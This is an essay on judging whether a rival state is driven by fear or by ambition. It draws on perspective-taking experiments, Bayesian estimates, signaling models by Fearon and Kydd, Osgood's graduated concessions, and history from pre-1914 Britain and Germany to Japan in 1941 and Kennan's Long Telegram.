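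Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after inviting some of them to consider the Chinese or Indian leader's view. They report in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, on the JOP blog, that the invitation barely raised average support for the treaty, although it had a larger effect on independents and moderate Republicans. Where it raised support, it did so mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country. Warmth may help to get a treaty ratified, but it doesn't make people's estimates of the other country's motives more accurate.

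Perspective-taking seems riskier when the parties are competing. Abbe describes a game in which Chinese students sent money to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive, because they expected an opponent to be unkind. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, however, pairs reached more peaceful outcomes when both players took the other's perspective. Pairs who felt more empathy, meaning emotional concern, reached fewer peaceful outcomes. An official may therefore do better to work out what the rival thinks than to try to share its feelings.

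### Excusing ambition as fear

The opposite mistake is to treat a greedy rival as a frightened one. An observer who knows about audience costs, factions and stock phrases can easily make it, dismissing a specific threat as a performance for citizens at home and a vague one as bluster. If the threats continue after a concession, he can say that the rival doubts the concession will last. Any of these explanations may be true, but an observer who always finds one is as closed to evidence as Dulles was. Wong's study of Chinese threats over Taiwan gives reason not to assume that such language is empty.

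The appeasement of Nazi Germany is the best-known example of this mistake, but governments can make it without a general policy of concessions. On 25 July 1990, Saddam Hussein summoned April Glaspie, the American ambassador in Baghdad, and complained that his neighbours were waging economic war on Iraq by keeping oil prices low. His troops were already gathering near Kuwait. Glaspie reported to Washington that Saddam was worried and that he surely wanted a peaceful settlement. Eight days later Iraq invaded Kuwait and soon occupied all of it.

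Glaspie was probably right that Saddam was worried, since Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran. But a worried ruler can also want his neighbour's oil, as in Glaser's mixed case. The United States was not trying to contain Iraq in 1990, but it would be just as unsafe to infer that a rival under containment is hostile only because it is worried.

Some observers make this mistake because they think the rival is like them. In a study that Abbe describes, American adults said they would prefer to reduce military activity in the South China Sea. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese citizens wanted the same, while those who felt little similarity relied more on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate. Neither group used evidence about the Chinese government's intentions.

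Self-interest can have the same effect. A government that cannot sustain a confrontation, or whose companies depend on sales to the rival, finds it convenient to believe that the rival is only afraid. The rival may encourage this belief, because a greedy state gains sympathy and perhaps concessions by sounding frightened. An official who has staked his career on better relations will also be slow to admit that the rival has been exploiting them.

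If Pomeroy is right, feeling weak may also lead the leaders of weaker states to underestimate danger and fail to prepare for it. A containing power might then exaggerate a rival's threats while its allies excuse them, although differences in trade or distance could also explain this disagreement.

Both mistakes can come from what Abbe calls the single-motive fallacy. In 2003, the American-led authority in Iraq purged senior members of the Baath Party because it assumed they were true believers, although people join ruling parties for many reasons. An observer who attributes everything a rival says to fear of encirclement makes the same mistake, but assumes a more sympathetic motive.

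A containing government probably mistakes reactive hostility for intrinsic hostility more often than the reverse, because it feels strong and dislikes being blamed for the rival's anger. Governments and businesses that would suffer from a confrontation are probably more likely to make the opposite error and excuse intrinsic hostility as a reaction to containment. No one knows how often each error happens, because historians rarely agree on what the rival wanted.

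Some evolutionary psychologists defend a bias towards suspicion, arguing that mistaking an enemy for a friend does more harm than the reverse. That is plausible for a small group at risk of ambush. Between nuclear powers, however, needless escalation could do as much harm as failing to recognise an aggressor.

### Whether training or procedure helps

Training that only makes officials more charitable would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Suppose analysts assess 50 frightened rivals and 50 greedy ones. They mistake 20 of the frightened rivals for greedy ones and 10 of the greedy rivals for frightened ones. After a course in empathy, they misjudge only 10 frightened rivals but 20 greedy ones, so they still make 30 mistakes. A fair test of training has to include both kinds of rival, and an experiment that only measures people's willingness to escalate cannot show whether their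 judgment has improved.

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, surveyed 839 Americans to measure how accurately people predict why others find something dangerous. Half of them rated nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, to describe why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them. The others predicted how people with that concern would answer. She counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the plausible range of worried people's answers, and compared the results with random guessing.

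People who shared the belief in the danger predicted the answers better than chance. The predictions of those who did not share it fell within the plausible range less often than random guesses would have. Their wrong answers were still closer to that range than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the people whose answers they were predicting. Considering those people's emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy.

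By analogy, an official who considers an export ban harmless may be unable to work out why the rival fears it, however hard he tries. Landau-Wells's participants had an easier task in some ways, since nobody was trying to deceive them, but professionals can study a rival for years.

This is a reason to ask about a rival's motives rather than imagine them. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means gathering information about those motives and checking one's assumptions against it. Contact can also correct the rival's misreading. In 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart because he believed Beijing feared an imminent American attack. A greedy rival can lie in such conversations, so they are more useful for removing specific misunderstandings than for judging its character.

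Until 2020 the US Army taught a course at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, on how to think like an adversary. In one exercise, students described separately how they saw themselves, how they saw the adversary, how the adversary saw them and how it saw itself. This may expose an assumption that the rival must know one's intentions are good. Abbe also recommends the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. To guard against both errors, a team could imagine one failure in which a concession emboldened the rival and another in which pressure drove a frightened rival to attack.

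Slower decisions may help too. In one of Pomeroy's supplementary experiments, Americans who had to answer quickly about a future crisis over Taiwan were more likely to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions. That supports slowing down when the danger is too much suspicion, but it doesn't show that people with more time are better at recognising a real aggressor.

The most encouraging evidence comes from diplomacy. *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De‐escalation* uses interviews with former American officials to argue that deliberate efforts to empathize helped reduce tension between the United States and Iran from 2009 to 2016. Officials have reason to credit their own understanding for the results of a negotiation they worked on, and sanctions and the offer of relief also affected Iran's choices. Still, these officials had years of contact with the other side,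 which participants in a survey experiment lack.

Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call this skill "security dilemma sensibility". Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* quotes their definition, which includes understanding "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking" another state's fear. The definition also refers to the complexity of other states' intentions, so someone with this skill should notice ambition as well as fear. An official could practise it by writing down, before a restriction is eased, which responses would count against his present view of the rival. If he can't think of any, then, like Dulles, he holds a view that the rival's behaviour can't change.

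## Telling a frightened rival from an aggressive one

An official who writes down in advance what would change his mind has already begun to use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For each thing the rival might do, he also needs to estimate how likely a security seeker would be to do it and how likely a greedy state would be. The closer the two estimates are, the less he can learn from seeing the rival do it.

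### The evidence in an angry statement

Suppose the official has no idea which type he faces and puts the probability of a security seeker at 0.5. The rival then denounces a new restriction. If 90% of security seekers and 95% of greedy states would do the same, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49.

The table applies the formula to other behaviour. All the percentages are invented.

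| What the rival does | Security seekers who would do it | Greedy states that would do it | Probability of a security seeker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denounces a restriction** | 90% | 95% | 0.49 |
| **Stays silent about it** | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| **Turns hostile without provocation** | 20% | 70% | 0.22 |
| **Makes a costly gesture** | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| **Could make the gesture but doesn't** | 40% | 90% | 0.31 |

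Even if the speaker was sincere, the denunciation barely changes the estimate, because almost any government would have made it. Ten denunciations would lower the estimate to 0.37 if each were independent evidence. But stock phrases are rarely independent, so ten statements probably provide little more evidence than one.

More specific language can be more revealing. Suppose a rival responds to an export ban by claiming a neighbour's province, and that 5% of security seekers and 25% of greedy states would do this. The estimated probability that the rival is a security seeker then falls to 0.17. An analyst should therefore look for anything in a statement that goes beyond the expected complaint, and give less weight to how angry it sounds.

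Unprovoked hostility is much better evidence, but only if the observer is right that it was unprovoked. Americans who failed to see in 1950 that their advance towards the Yalu threatened China would have put Beijing's reaction in the table's row for unprovoked hostility. They would have lowered their estimate to 0.22 when they should have left it at about 0.49.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

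In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can send a costly signal. They can sink costs by spending up front, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making sure they will suffer later, usually through audience costs, if they break their word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff and that his model didn't explain why.

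Fearon's examples mostly concern threats, but governments can also use both methods to reassure rivals. A government that scraps its missiles sinks a cost, and one that signs a treaty with inspections and penalties ties its hands. Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that scholars usually treat the two as alternatives, although a single treaty could plausibly do both.

An expensive gesture isn't reassuring if a greedy state would make it too. In the assurance game, a security seeker gets 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race, so it would spend up to 2 to win the other side's trust. A greedy state that gets 4 from exploiting that trust, and 1 from a race, would spend up to 3. It can therefore outspend the security seeker on lavish gifts. To be reassuring, a gesture has to hurt a greedy state more than a security seeker, which usually means giving up something a greedy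 state would need for an attack.

Ideally, a penalty would fall only on aggressors, since a security seeker would never expect to incur it. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and a government or an AI company isn't bound by a promise it can freely rewrite. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this makes reassurance harder than showing resolve. A state that is ready to fight can often prove it without giving anything up, while a state that wants peace usually has to make itself more vulnerable. If he is right, two frightened governments will find it easier to convince each other that they would fight than that they would prefer peace.

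### Kydd's condition for a revealing gesture

Kydd also worked out when a gesture can overcome suspicion. The central result of Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In each of the model's two rounds, both sides choose at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race. Each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

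In this example of the model, a security seeker has the same payoffs as in the assurance game: 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for exploiting the other side, 1 for a race and 0 for being exploited. A greedy state gets 3 for exploiting the other side and 2 for mutual restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged. The payoffs in the opening round are these numbers multiplied by α, which measures the stakes in that round. Let t be each side's trust, the probability it gives to the other being a security seeker.

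Suppose both sides expect security seekers to begin with restraint and greedy states to begin by racing. A greedy state that fakes restraint loses α in the first round whatever the other side does, because it gets 2α instead of 3α if the other side restrains itself and 0 instead of α if the other side races. With probability t, it has deceived a security seeker and can exploit that trust in the second round to get 3 instead of the 1 it would get from a race. Faking restraint therefore leaves it worse off if α is greater than 2t.

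A security seeker that starts with restraint gains α if the other side does the same and loses α if the other side races. When t is below a half, its expected loss is α(1 − 2t). But it also has a probability t of securing mutual restraint in the second round, which is worth 2 more than a race. The risk is worth taking if α(1 − 2t) is less than 2t.

A gesture therefore separates the two types when

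2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

With trust at one third, the opening stakes must be between 0.67 and 2 times those of the second round. If they are lower, the gesture is trivial enough for greedy states to fake. If they are higher, even security seekers will hold back because a mistake would be ruinous. Once trust reaches a half, there is no upper limit with these payoffs.

Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd concluded that genuine security seekers can always find suitable gestures, however mistrustful they are at the start. The formula supports this conclusion, because the upper limit is always above the lower one. But the gap can be very small. With trust at 0.1, the stakes have to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and no government can measure the importance of an arms agreement that precisely. The gap also shrinks when being exploited does more harm. If exploitation leaves the victim with a payoff of −2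 instead of 0, and trust is one third, the range is only 0.29 to 0.40. A rival that containment has weakened may therefore have to begin with smaller gestures, with less room for error in choosing them.

Some gestures avoid part of this problem because the other side can't exploit them. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic policies often build more trust than arms reductions do. A government that releases political prisoners reveals something about itself without weakening its defences, as Gorbachev's reforms did in the 1980s. But domestic and foreign aims are only loosely connected, and many governments that treated their own citizens well have treated their neighbours badly.

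### A laboratory test of the model

Kydd assumes that players are perfectly rational. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tests whether real people behave as he predicts. In the experiment, 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played the game for money at Purdue University. Sessions lasted 24 to 43 games and produced 8,046 observations in total.

In every game, the software paired two players at random and secretly made each one benign or hostile, with payoffs in the same proportions as those above. In the second round, benign players earned $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting the other player, and hostile players earned the reverse. Everyone knew the probability that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second. After the first round, each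 player guessed the other's type, said how confident they were, and won 50 cents if the guess was right.

The signals worked roughly as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85%, but players rarely risked sending one. Players also trusted a signal more when its sender had risked more. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the opening stakes were intermediate.

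However, benign pairs cooperated less often than the model predicts. It predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust taken together, their best rate was just over 40%, and with high trust it peaked at 54%. With low trust and intermediate stakes, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs ended in needless conflict.

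Much of this caution cost players money. Benign players defected 43% of the time when cooperating in the opening round was the better choice, given how other players actually behaved. In one high-trust version, cooperating was worth an average of 91 cents and defecting 65 cents. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79% for the cooperators, and a cooperative signal raised their trust by less. Some of them may have disliked risk, but that wouldn't explain why they guessed worse.

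Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is irrational under these conditions but common enough to matter. So offensive realism may be a fair description of what some governments will do, even if it is a poor guide to what they should do. It is unclear how far this applies to real governments, which can negotiate but never know the exact odds that a rival is benign.

### How observers receive a rising power's words and acts

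*Quick on the Draw*, a study of how Americans interpret other states' intentions, notes that most experiments on costly signals have tested hostile ones and finds that people believe such signals only under certain conditions. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) compared reassuring words with reassuring acts by surveying 813 staff of American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public.

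All participants read about an undemocratic country that was growing fast and would be much more powerful in 25 years. In some versions, its foreign aid followed international best practice and helped ordinary people. In others, it ignored best practice and mostly enriched local elites. Separately, the country's leaders either said they were satisfied with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank or demanded more power in them.

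The country's acts affected the professionals' views more than its speeches did. When its aid was good, 30% of them saw it as a threat to American security, compared with 56% when its aid was bad. The figure was 39% when its leaders sounded satisfied and 46% when they complained. Good aid also raised support for giving the country a larger say in international institutions from 39% to about two thirds, while satisfied speeches had almost no effect on that support.

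The effect of a country's rhetoric depended on its actions. When its aid was bad, about 56% of professionals saw a threat whatever its leaders said. When its aid was good, satisfied speeches lowered the share who saw a threat by another 15 points. The public responded in nearly the same way. A rival that softens its rhetoric without changing its policy will therefore probably get little credit, and one that has changed its policy may lose some of the benefit if its spokesmen keep up the old denunciations.

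These respondents may have been reassured too easily. A patient greedy state could also run an honest aid programme for years, so good aid is a weak signal by Kydd's standard. The complaint about voting power was also far milder than the rhetoric in most real rivalries.

### Osgood's graduated concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to look for a frightened rival, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government starts with a small concession that the other can verify. It announces the step beforehand, explains that it belongs to a longer programme, and invites the rival to respond in whatever way it chooses. It then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed to anything. If the rival responds in kind, the government makes a larger concession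 next. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly on that point. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate against an attack.

The announcement matters because a rival can explain away an unexplained concession, as Dulles did with the Soviet troop cuts of 1956. A published schedule also makes it a little harder for the government to stop, since it will look foolish if it does so without a reason. Osgood didn't want each step to wait for an agreement because mistrustful governments can haggle for years over what counts as a fair exchange.

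A series of steps can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose 70% of security seekers and 50% of greedy states would respond to a small concession. A response raises the estimated probability that the rival is a security seeker from 0.5 to 0.58. If 60% and 30% of those still taking part would respond to a larger concession, a second response raises it to 0.74. A third and riskier exchange, which 50% and 10% of those remaining would accept, raises it to 0.93 if the rival accepts. If the rival didn't respond to the first concession, the estimate would fall only to 0.38, which is a good reason to try more than once.

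Small concessions are safe, but a greedy state can easily fake the response to them. Osgood's programme helps identify a rival's motives only once the steps are large enough that faking would harm a greedy state. Before giving up anything it can't do without, a government following his advice should therefore ask for responses that would reveal the rival's motives.

The usual historical example is President Kennedy's announcement on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous autumn, so they might have reached an agreement without Kennedy's announcement.

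### When the odds justify reassurance

A government has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let Ls be the loss from pressing a security seeker, which includes a needless arms race and perhaps a war. Let Lg be the loss from reassuring a greedy state, such as territory or a military lead. If p is the probability that the rival is a security seeker, pressing has an expected loss of pLs and reassuring has an expected loss of (1 − p)Lg. Reassurance is the better choice when (1 − p)Lg is less than pLs, or

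p > Lg / (Ls + Lg).

If Ls is 4 and Lg is 6, the threshold is 6 / (4 + 6), or 0.6. The official who started at 0.5 should press. The rival's denunciation lowered his estimate to 0.49, which doesn't change that decision. A costly gesture would raise his estimate to 0.86, which should change his policy. At this threshold, an ordinary denunciation can change the decision only if his estimate was between 0.60 and 0.61.

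The official can use the same rule to work out how much more information is worth. If he presses at a probability of 0.5, his expected loss is 2. Suppose he could first give the rival a chance to make the costly gesture, then reassure it if it did and press if it didn't. He would wrongly press the 40% of security seekers that fail to make the gesture and wrongly reassure the 10% of greedy states that fake it. His expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 6, or 1.1. He should therefore accept a loss of up to 0.9 to create that chance, for instance by making one of Osgood's small concessions, even though full reassurance would be too risky.

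People who agree about a rival may still disagree about policy because they fear different losses. An offensive realist who puts Lg at 96 and Ls at 4 will not reassure a rival until p exceeds 0.96. If Ls were as large as Lg, as it might be between nuclear powers, the threshold would be only 0.5.

### Imitation, noise, mixed motives and new leaders

All this depends on greedy states being unlikely to make the gesture. If 40% of them would fake it instead of 10%, the official's estimate rises only to 0.6, exactly the threshold. Faking is most tempting for a rising power. Yoder points out that a weak state may cooperate because it has no choice, and that its behaviour then reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. An observer has more reason to worry about faking by a moderately greedy state that can wait than by the greediest states, which would rather take what they want now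 than spend years earning trust.

The best protection against deception is to ask for gestures that will still restrict the rival when it is stronger. Destroying landing craft is a better gesture than moving them inland, because the state would have to rebuild them before it could invade an island, whereas it could simply bring back craft it had moved. If an observer publishes a list of easy gestures that would satisfy him, both frightened and aggressive rivals will probably make them.

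An observer's mistakes can also make a good signal less useful. Suppose he misreads one act in five, sometimes taking a gesture for a trick and sometimes seeing a gesture where there was none. He would then think he saw the costly gesture from 56% of security seekers and 26% of greedy states, and it would raise his estimate that the rival is a security seeker to 0.68 instead of 0.86. Inspections reduce this problem, as do repeated gestures if the observer's mistakes are independent. But an observer like Dulles makes the same mistake every time, so more gestures won't help him.

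Mixed motives are harder to deal with because the formula treats a rival as one type or the other, while a state may want security on one border and conquest on another. Yoder adds that an observer often can't tell which issue a gesture concerns. A greedy state will say that its concessions reflect its attitude to whatever the observer cares about most, and that its hostile acts concern something minor. A government can partly allow for this by making a separate estimate for each major dispute. It might conclude that a rival is probably content with current trade rules but wants a neighbour's territory, and so offer reassurance on trade while defending the neighbour.

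A rival's motives can also change. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* presents a model in which a state's dealings with others can alter what it wants. Then p depends partly on the observer's policy, and a government that mistakes a tolerable rival for a greedy one and presses it for long enough may make it greedy. The decision rule leaves this out, so it probably underestimates the harm of pressing.

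New leaders make old evidence less useful. Suppose a costly gesture has raised the estimate to 0.86, but each year there is a 20% chance that a new leader takes over, and the observer knows nothing about that leader. Without fresh evidence, the estimate falls to 0.62 after five years and drops below the threshold of 0.6 in the sixth. An unfavourable estimate of 0.22 should likewise rise to 0.41 after five years, although governments rarely seem to give a new leader of a hostile state that much benefit of the doubt. Physical changes last longer than promises, since a successor can repudiate a speech quickly but may need years to rebuild a missile force.

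### Combining firmness with reassurance

A government can press a rival on some issues and concede on others. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Yoder cites, observed that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, since a man who hears "stop or I'll shoot" has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. A government that imposes a restriction should therefore say what would end it, and keep its word. If officials keep adding conditions, even a rival that would have complied will learn not to comply.

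Firmness can also make a rival's gestures more informative. In Yoder, *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state is unsure what a rising one wants. By adopting limited containment short of war, it gives the rising state less reason to send dishonest signals. A possible explanation comes from Kydd's model, in which a greedy state fakes restraint to exploit the other side later. If defensive preparations cut the value of that exploitation from 3 to 2.5, while mutual restraint stays as attractive as before, then with trust at one third, the lowest stakes at which a gesture is revealing fall from 0.67 to 0.5. Some gestures that greedy states would otherwise have faked are then no longer worth faking. A security seeker loses nothing from these preparations, since it never planned to exploit anyone.

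This works only if the firmness doesn't reduce what the rival would gain from mutual restraint. Fortifying a threatened border meets that condition better than trying to shrink the rival's whole economy. A rival that only wants security has little to gain from a risky conciliatory gesture if it expects to become poorer and weaker however it behaves. When it makes no such gesture, the other side will wrongly take that as evidence of aggression.

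The rival, in turn, may take the government's firmness as a sign of greed. The government can limit this suspicion by choosing measures that a frightened state in its position would plausibly take, and by pairing them with a gesture that a greedy state would not make.

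## What past rivalries show

Officials dealing with a current rival seldom learn whether they judged its motives correctly. Historians studying past rivalries have a better chance of getting this right, because they know what happened next and can often read what each government wrote in secret. They can therefore apply the tests of timing, proportion, relief and the private record to much fuller evidence.

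### Britain and Germany before 1914

German leaders complained that Britain was encircling them. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and kept its navy well ahead of Germany's. In November 1906 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag that a policy of encircling Germany would endanger the peace of Europe.

Hostile German language about Britain long predated these agreements. Bismarck made threatening speeches in the 1880s, in 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II publicly congratulated the Transvaal on defeating a British raid, and by 1900 Germany had passed two large naval laws. The agreements can't have caused any of that, though other British acts may have contributed. During the Boer War, for example, the Royal Navy seized three German mail steamers, searched two of them thoroughly, and found nothing to justify the seizure.

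Early in 1907, two British officials drew opposite lessons from Britain's disputes with Germany. Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, reviewed more than twenty years of disputes over Africa, the Pacific and China. By his account, Germany began each one with a hostile act, Britain made a concession, and relations were friendly until Germany's next demand. In New Guinea, Germany persuaded Britain to delay an occupation until they could agree on a boundary, then raised its own flag over some of the same territory. Crowe compared Germany's conduct since 1890 to blackmail, in which each payment brings the victim a shorter period of peace.

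Crowe offered two explanations, that Germany was aiming to dominate Europe and the seas or that its policy was confused and had no settled aim. He saw a flaw in the first, because a Germany with such a plan would have tried to keep Britain friendly until it was ready to strike. But he argued that Britain didn't need to choose between them, because a Germany that drifted into dominance would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. He advised Britain to accept German trade, coaling stations and shipbuilding, to build two warships for every German one, and to stop making concessions without getting anything in return.

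This is a clever way to avoid having to identify a rival's motives, but it works only if the policy is harmless to a well-meaning rival. A Germany that feared for its own shipping could have been alarmed by two British warships for every German one.

Thomas Sanderson, recently retired as the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied in February. He disputed some details but mostly explained the same events by Germany's circumstances. Germany had been united for only 35 years and had jealous neighbours on both sides. Bismarck had opposed colonies until he faced defeat in parliament over them. He then had to justify how little he had obtained, and the natural way to do that was to blame Britain. If Sanderson was right, much of the early hostile rhetoric was instrumental, aimed at German voters. Sanderson added that to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the British Empire must look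 like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe" who screamed whenever anyone came near his gouty fingers and toes.

Crowe wrote his answers in the margin, and they show that facts could do little to settle the disagreement. Sanderson thought Germany had encouraged the Transvaal in order to get a bargain over Portugal's colonies, and Crowe noted that this confirmed his own theory of blackmail. Yet the two men agreed on most of the policy. Like Crowe, Sanderson thought it absurd to give Germany anything important without getting something in return, although he wanted Britain to leave room for German expansion because "a great and growing nation cannot be repressed".

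Sir Frank Lascelles, the British ambassador in Berlin, found the Kaiser's tone hard to report. Wilhelm once responded to a welcome message from London by telling him, "The noodles seem to have had a lucid interval." Lascelles offered to report that His Majesty was satisfied, and Wilhelm told him to make it "great interest and great satisfaction". Lascelles thought anyone who judged Wilhelm by his words would have good reason to call him a danger to peace, but he pointed out that the Kaiser had reigned for nineteen years without starting a war.

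Wilhelm also misjudged Britain. Van Evera counts him among the leaders who expected threats to make others compliant, and says he failed to see that Britain had a vital interest in stopping any one state from dominating the continent. Bismarck had earlier made the same mistake about threats. According to Crowe, he bullied the smaller German states, hoping they would follow Prussia for the sake of a quiet life, but nearly all of them sided with Austria in the war of 1866.

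The relief test gives a mixed result. Crowe's list suggests that concessions brought only short periods of calm, although Sanderson replied that Britain had benefited greatly from the same bargains. From 1912 Germany gave its army priority over its fleet and negotiated with Britain over the Baghdad railway and the Portuguese colonies. Relations became noticeably warmer. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914, after a crisis in the Balkans that had little to do with any of these disputes.

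In the private record, ambition and fear are hard to separate. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called war unavoidable and said that the sooner it came, the better. The historian Fritz Fischer took such evidence as proof that Germany was making a bid for world power. Others read it as a sign that the German government feared Russia would overtake it. Historians also disagree about why Britain moved towards France and Russia. The traditional account is that the German fleet drove it to do so, while Keith Wilson argued that Britain sought agreements with those two countries because they could do its empire the most harm. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, considers it undecided whether a security dilemma caused the First World War. The timing does show that Germany wanted a larger place in the world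 before Britain began to organise against it.

### Germany in the 1930s

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and military aircraft, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland. The victors then removed or gave up most of these restrictions. They withdrew their own troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and effectively ended reparations in 1932. In 1935 Britain agreed to a German fleet 35% as large as its own. Britain did nothing when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France gave him the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia.

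The appeasement of Nazi Germany is one of the closest historical cases to a proper relief test, and Hitler's hostility did not subside. Four days before the Munich agreement, he called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. Ten days after it, he gave a speech at Saarbrücken attacking Winston Churchill and other British critics by name and saying that Germany would no longer put up with the supervision of governesses. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. His demands grew as the restrictions fell away, the opposite of what the spiral model predicts.

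Hitler's private statements show that his conciliatory speeches were a tactic. In February 1933, days after becoming chancellor, he told his generals that he meant to conquer living space in eastern Europe, as he had already written in *Mein Kampf*. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that Germany could solve its problem of space only by force. A year later he told a closed meeting of German journalists that circumstances had forced him to talk almost entirely of peace for years. A foreign analyst who judged him only by the hostility of his public language would have underestimated the threat he posed for most of the decade.

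A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler was an opportunist with the foreign aims of an ordinary German statesman. Few historians now accept this, partly because of what Germany did in the east during the war. The view that pressure influenced his timing has more support. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that Hitler chose to fight in 1939 partly because his opponents had begun to rearm and Germany's lead would soon disappear. Resentment of Versailles also helped him win votes, so a milder treaty might have kept him out of office. But by 1933, Britain needed to consider what concessions would do from then on. Jervis cites Nazi Germany as a state that was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to remake the world, and reassurance would do little to restrain such a state.

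### Japan in 1940–41

Japan's expansion in Asia began a decade before the American oil embargo that is often blamed for causing war between the two countries. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while still buying most of its oil from the United States. In September 1940 its troops entered northern Indochina, then a French colony, and the United States stopped sales of scrap iron and steel. In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina, from which it could threaten Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response, and by August the freeze had become an almost complete oil embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later.

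The expansion therefore can't be a response to the oil embargo, and neither can Japan's willingness to risk war. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders decided at a conference attended by Emperor Hirohito to continue the southward advance even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

The decision to start that war came afterwards, and the embargo did much to cause it. The navy had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight. Each month of negotiation used up fuel while the American fleet grew. In early September the leadership set a deadline for diplomacy, and in November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told another imperial conference that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it waited. Japanese newspapers meanwhile wrote of encirclement by the "ABCD powers" (the Americans, British, Chinese and Dutch).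 The private record matches this public language unusually well, since leaders who spoke of strangulation in the press were also calculating their oil supplies in secret.

No one properly tried easing the economic pressure on Japan. On 20 November 1941, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once in return for oil and the release of its assets. American officials drafted a temporary bargain but dropped it, and on 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina. A temporary bargain might have delayed the war until Germany no longer looked likely to win in Russia, and some Japanese leaders might then have become unwilling to risk fighting. It probably would not have got Japan out of China, since the army had refused for years to consider withdrawing.

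Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a total embargo. Jonathan Utley holds that he meant to let Japan keep buying some oil, but that officials under Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused to release the frozen Japanese funds to pay for it. Edward Miller thinks the freeze was meant to be harsh. If Utley is right, junior officials were responsible for the most provocative part of the policy, and Tokyo mistook it for the president's decision.

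Japanese leaders had made a similar misjudgment. They signed a pact with Germany and Italy in September 1940 largely to frighten the United States out of interfering, but American policy hardened. Van Evera groups Tojo with Wilhelm II.

Japan's hostility therefore had more than one form and more than one cause. The war in China would have continued without the embargo, but the attack on Pearl Harbor might not have happened, or at least not in 1941. An embargo can be a justified response to aggression and still turn an aggressor's limited war into a much larger one.

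### The Soviet Union: two telegrams

In February 1946 Washington asked its embassy in Moscow why the Soviet government was not cooperating with American plans for the postwar world. George Kennan replied in *"Long Telegram" to James Byrnes* (1946) that the Soviet leadership believed there could be "no permanent modus vivendi" with the United States. He wrote that the party line had little to do with conditions outside Russia and came mainly from "basic inner-Russian necessities". He thought experience had already shown that capitalist and socialist states could live together profitably, so he thought the obstacle was what Soviet leaders believed and needed. On this view, American restraint would have had almost no effect on what they said.

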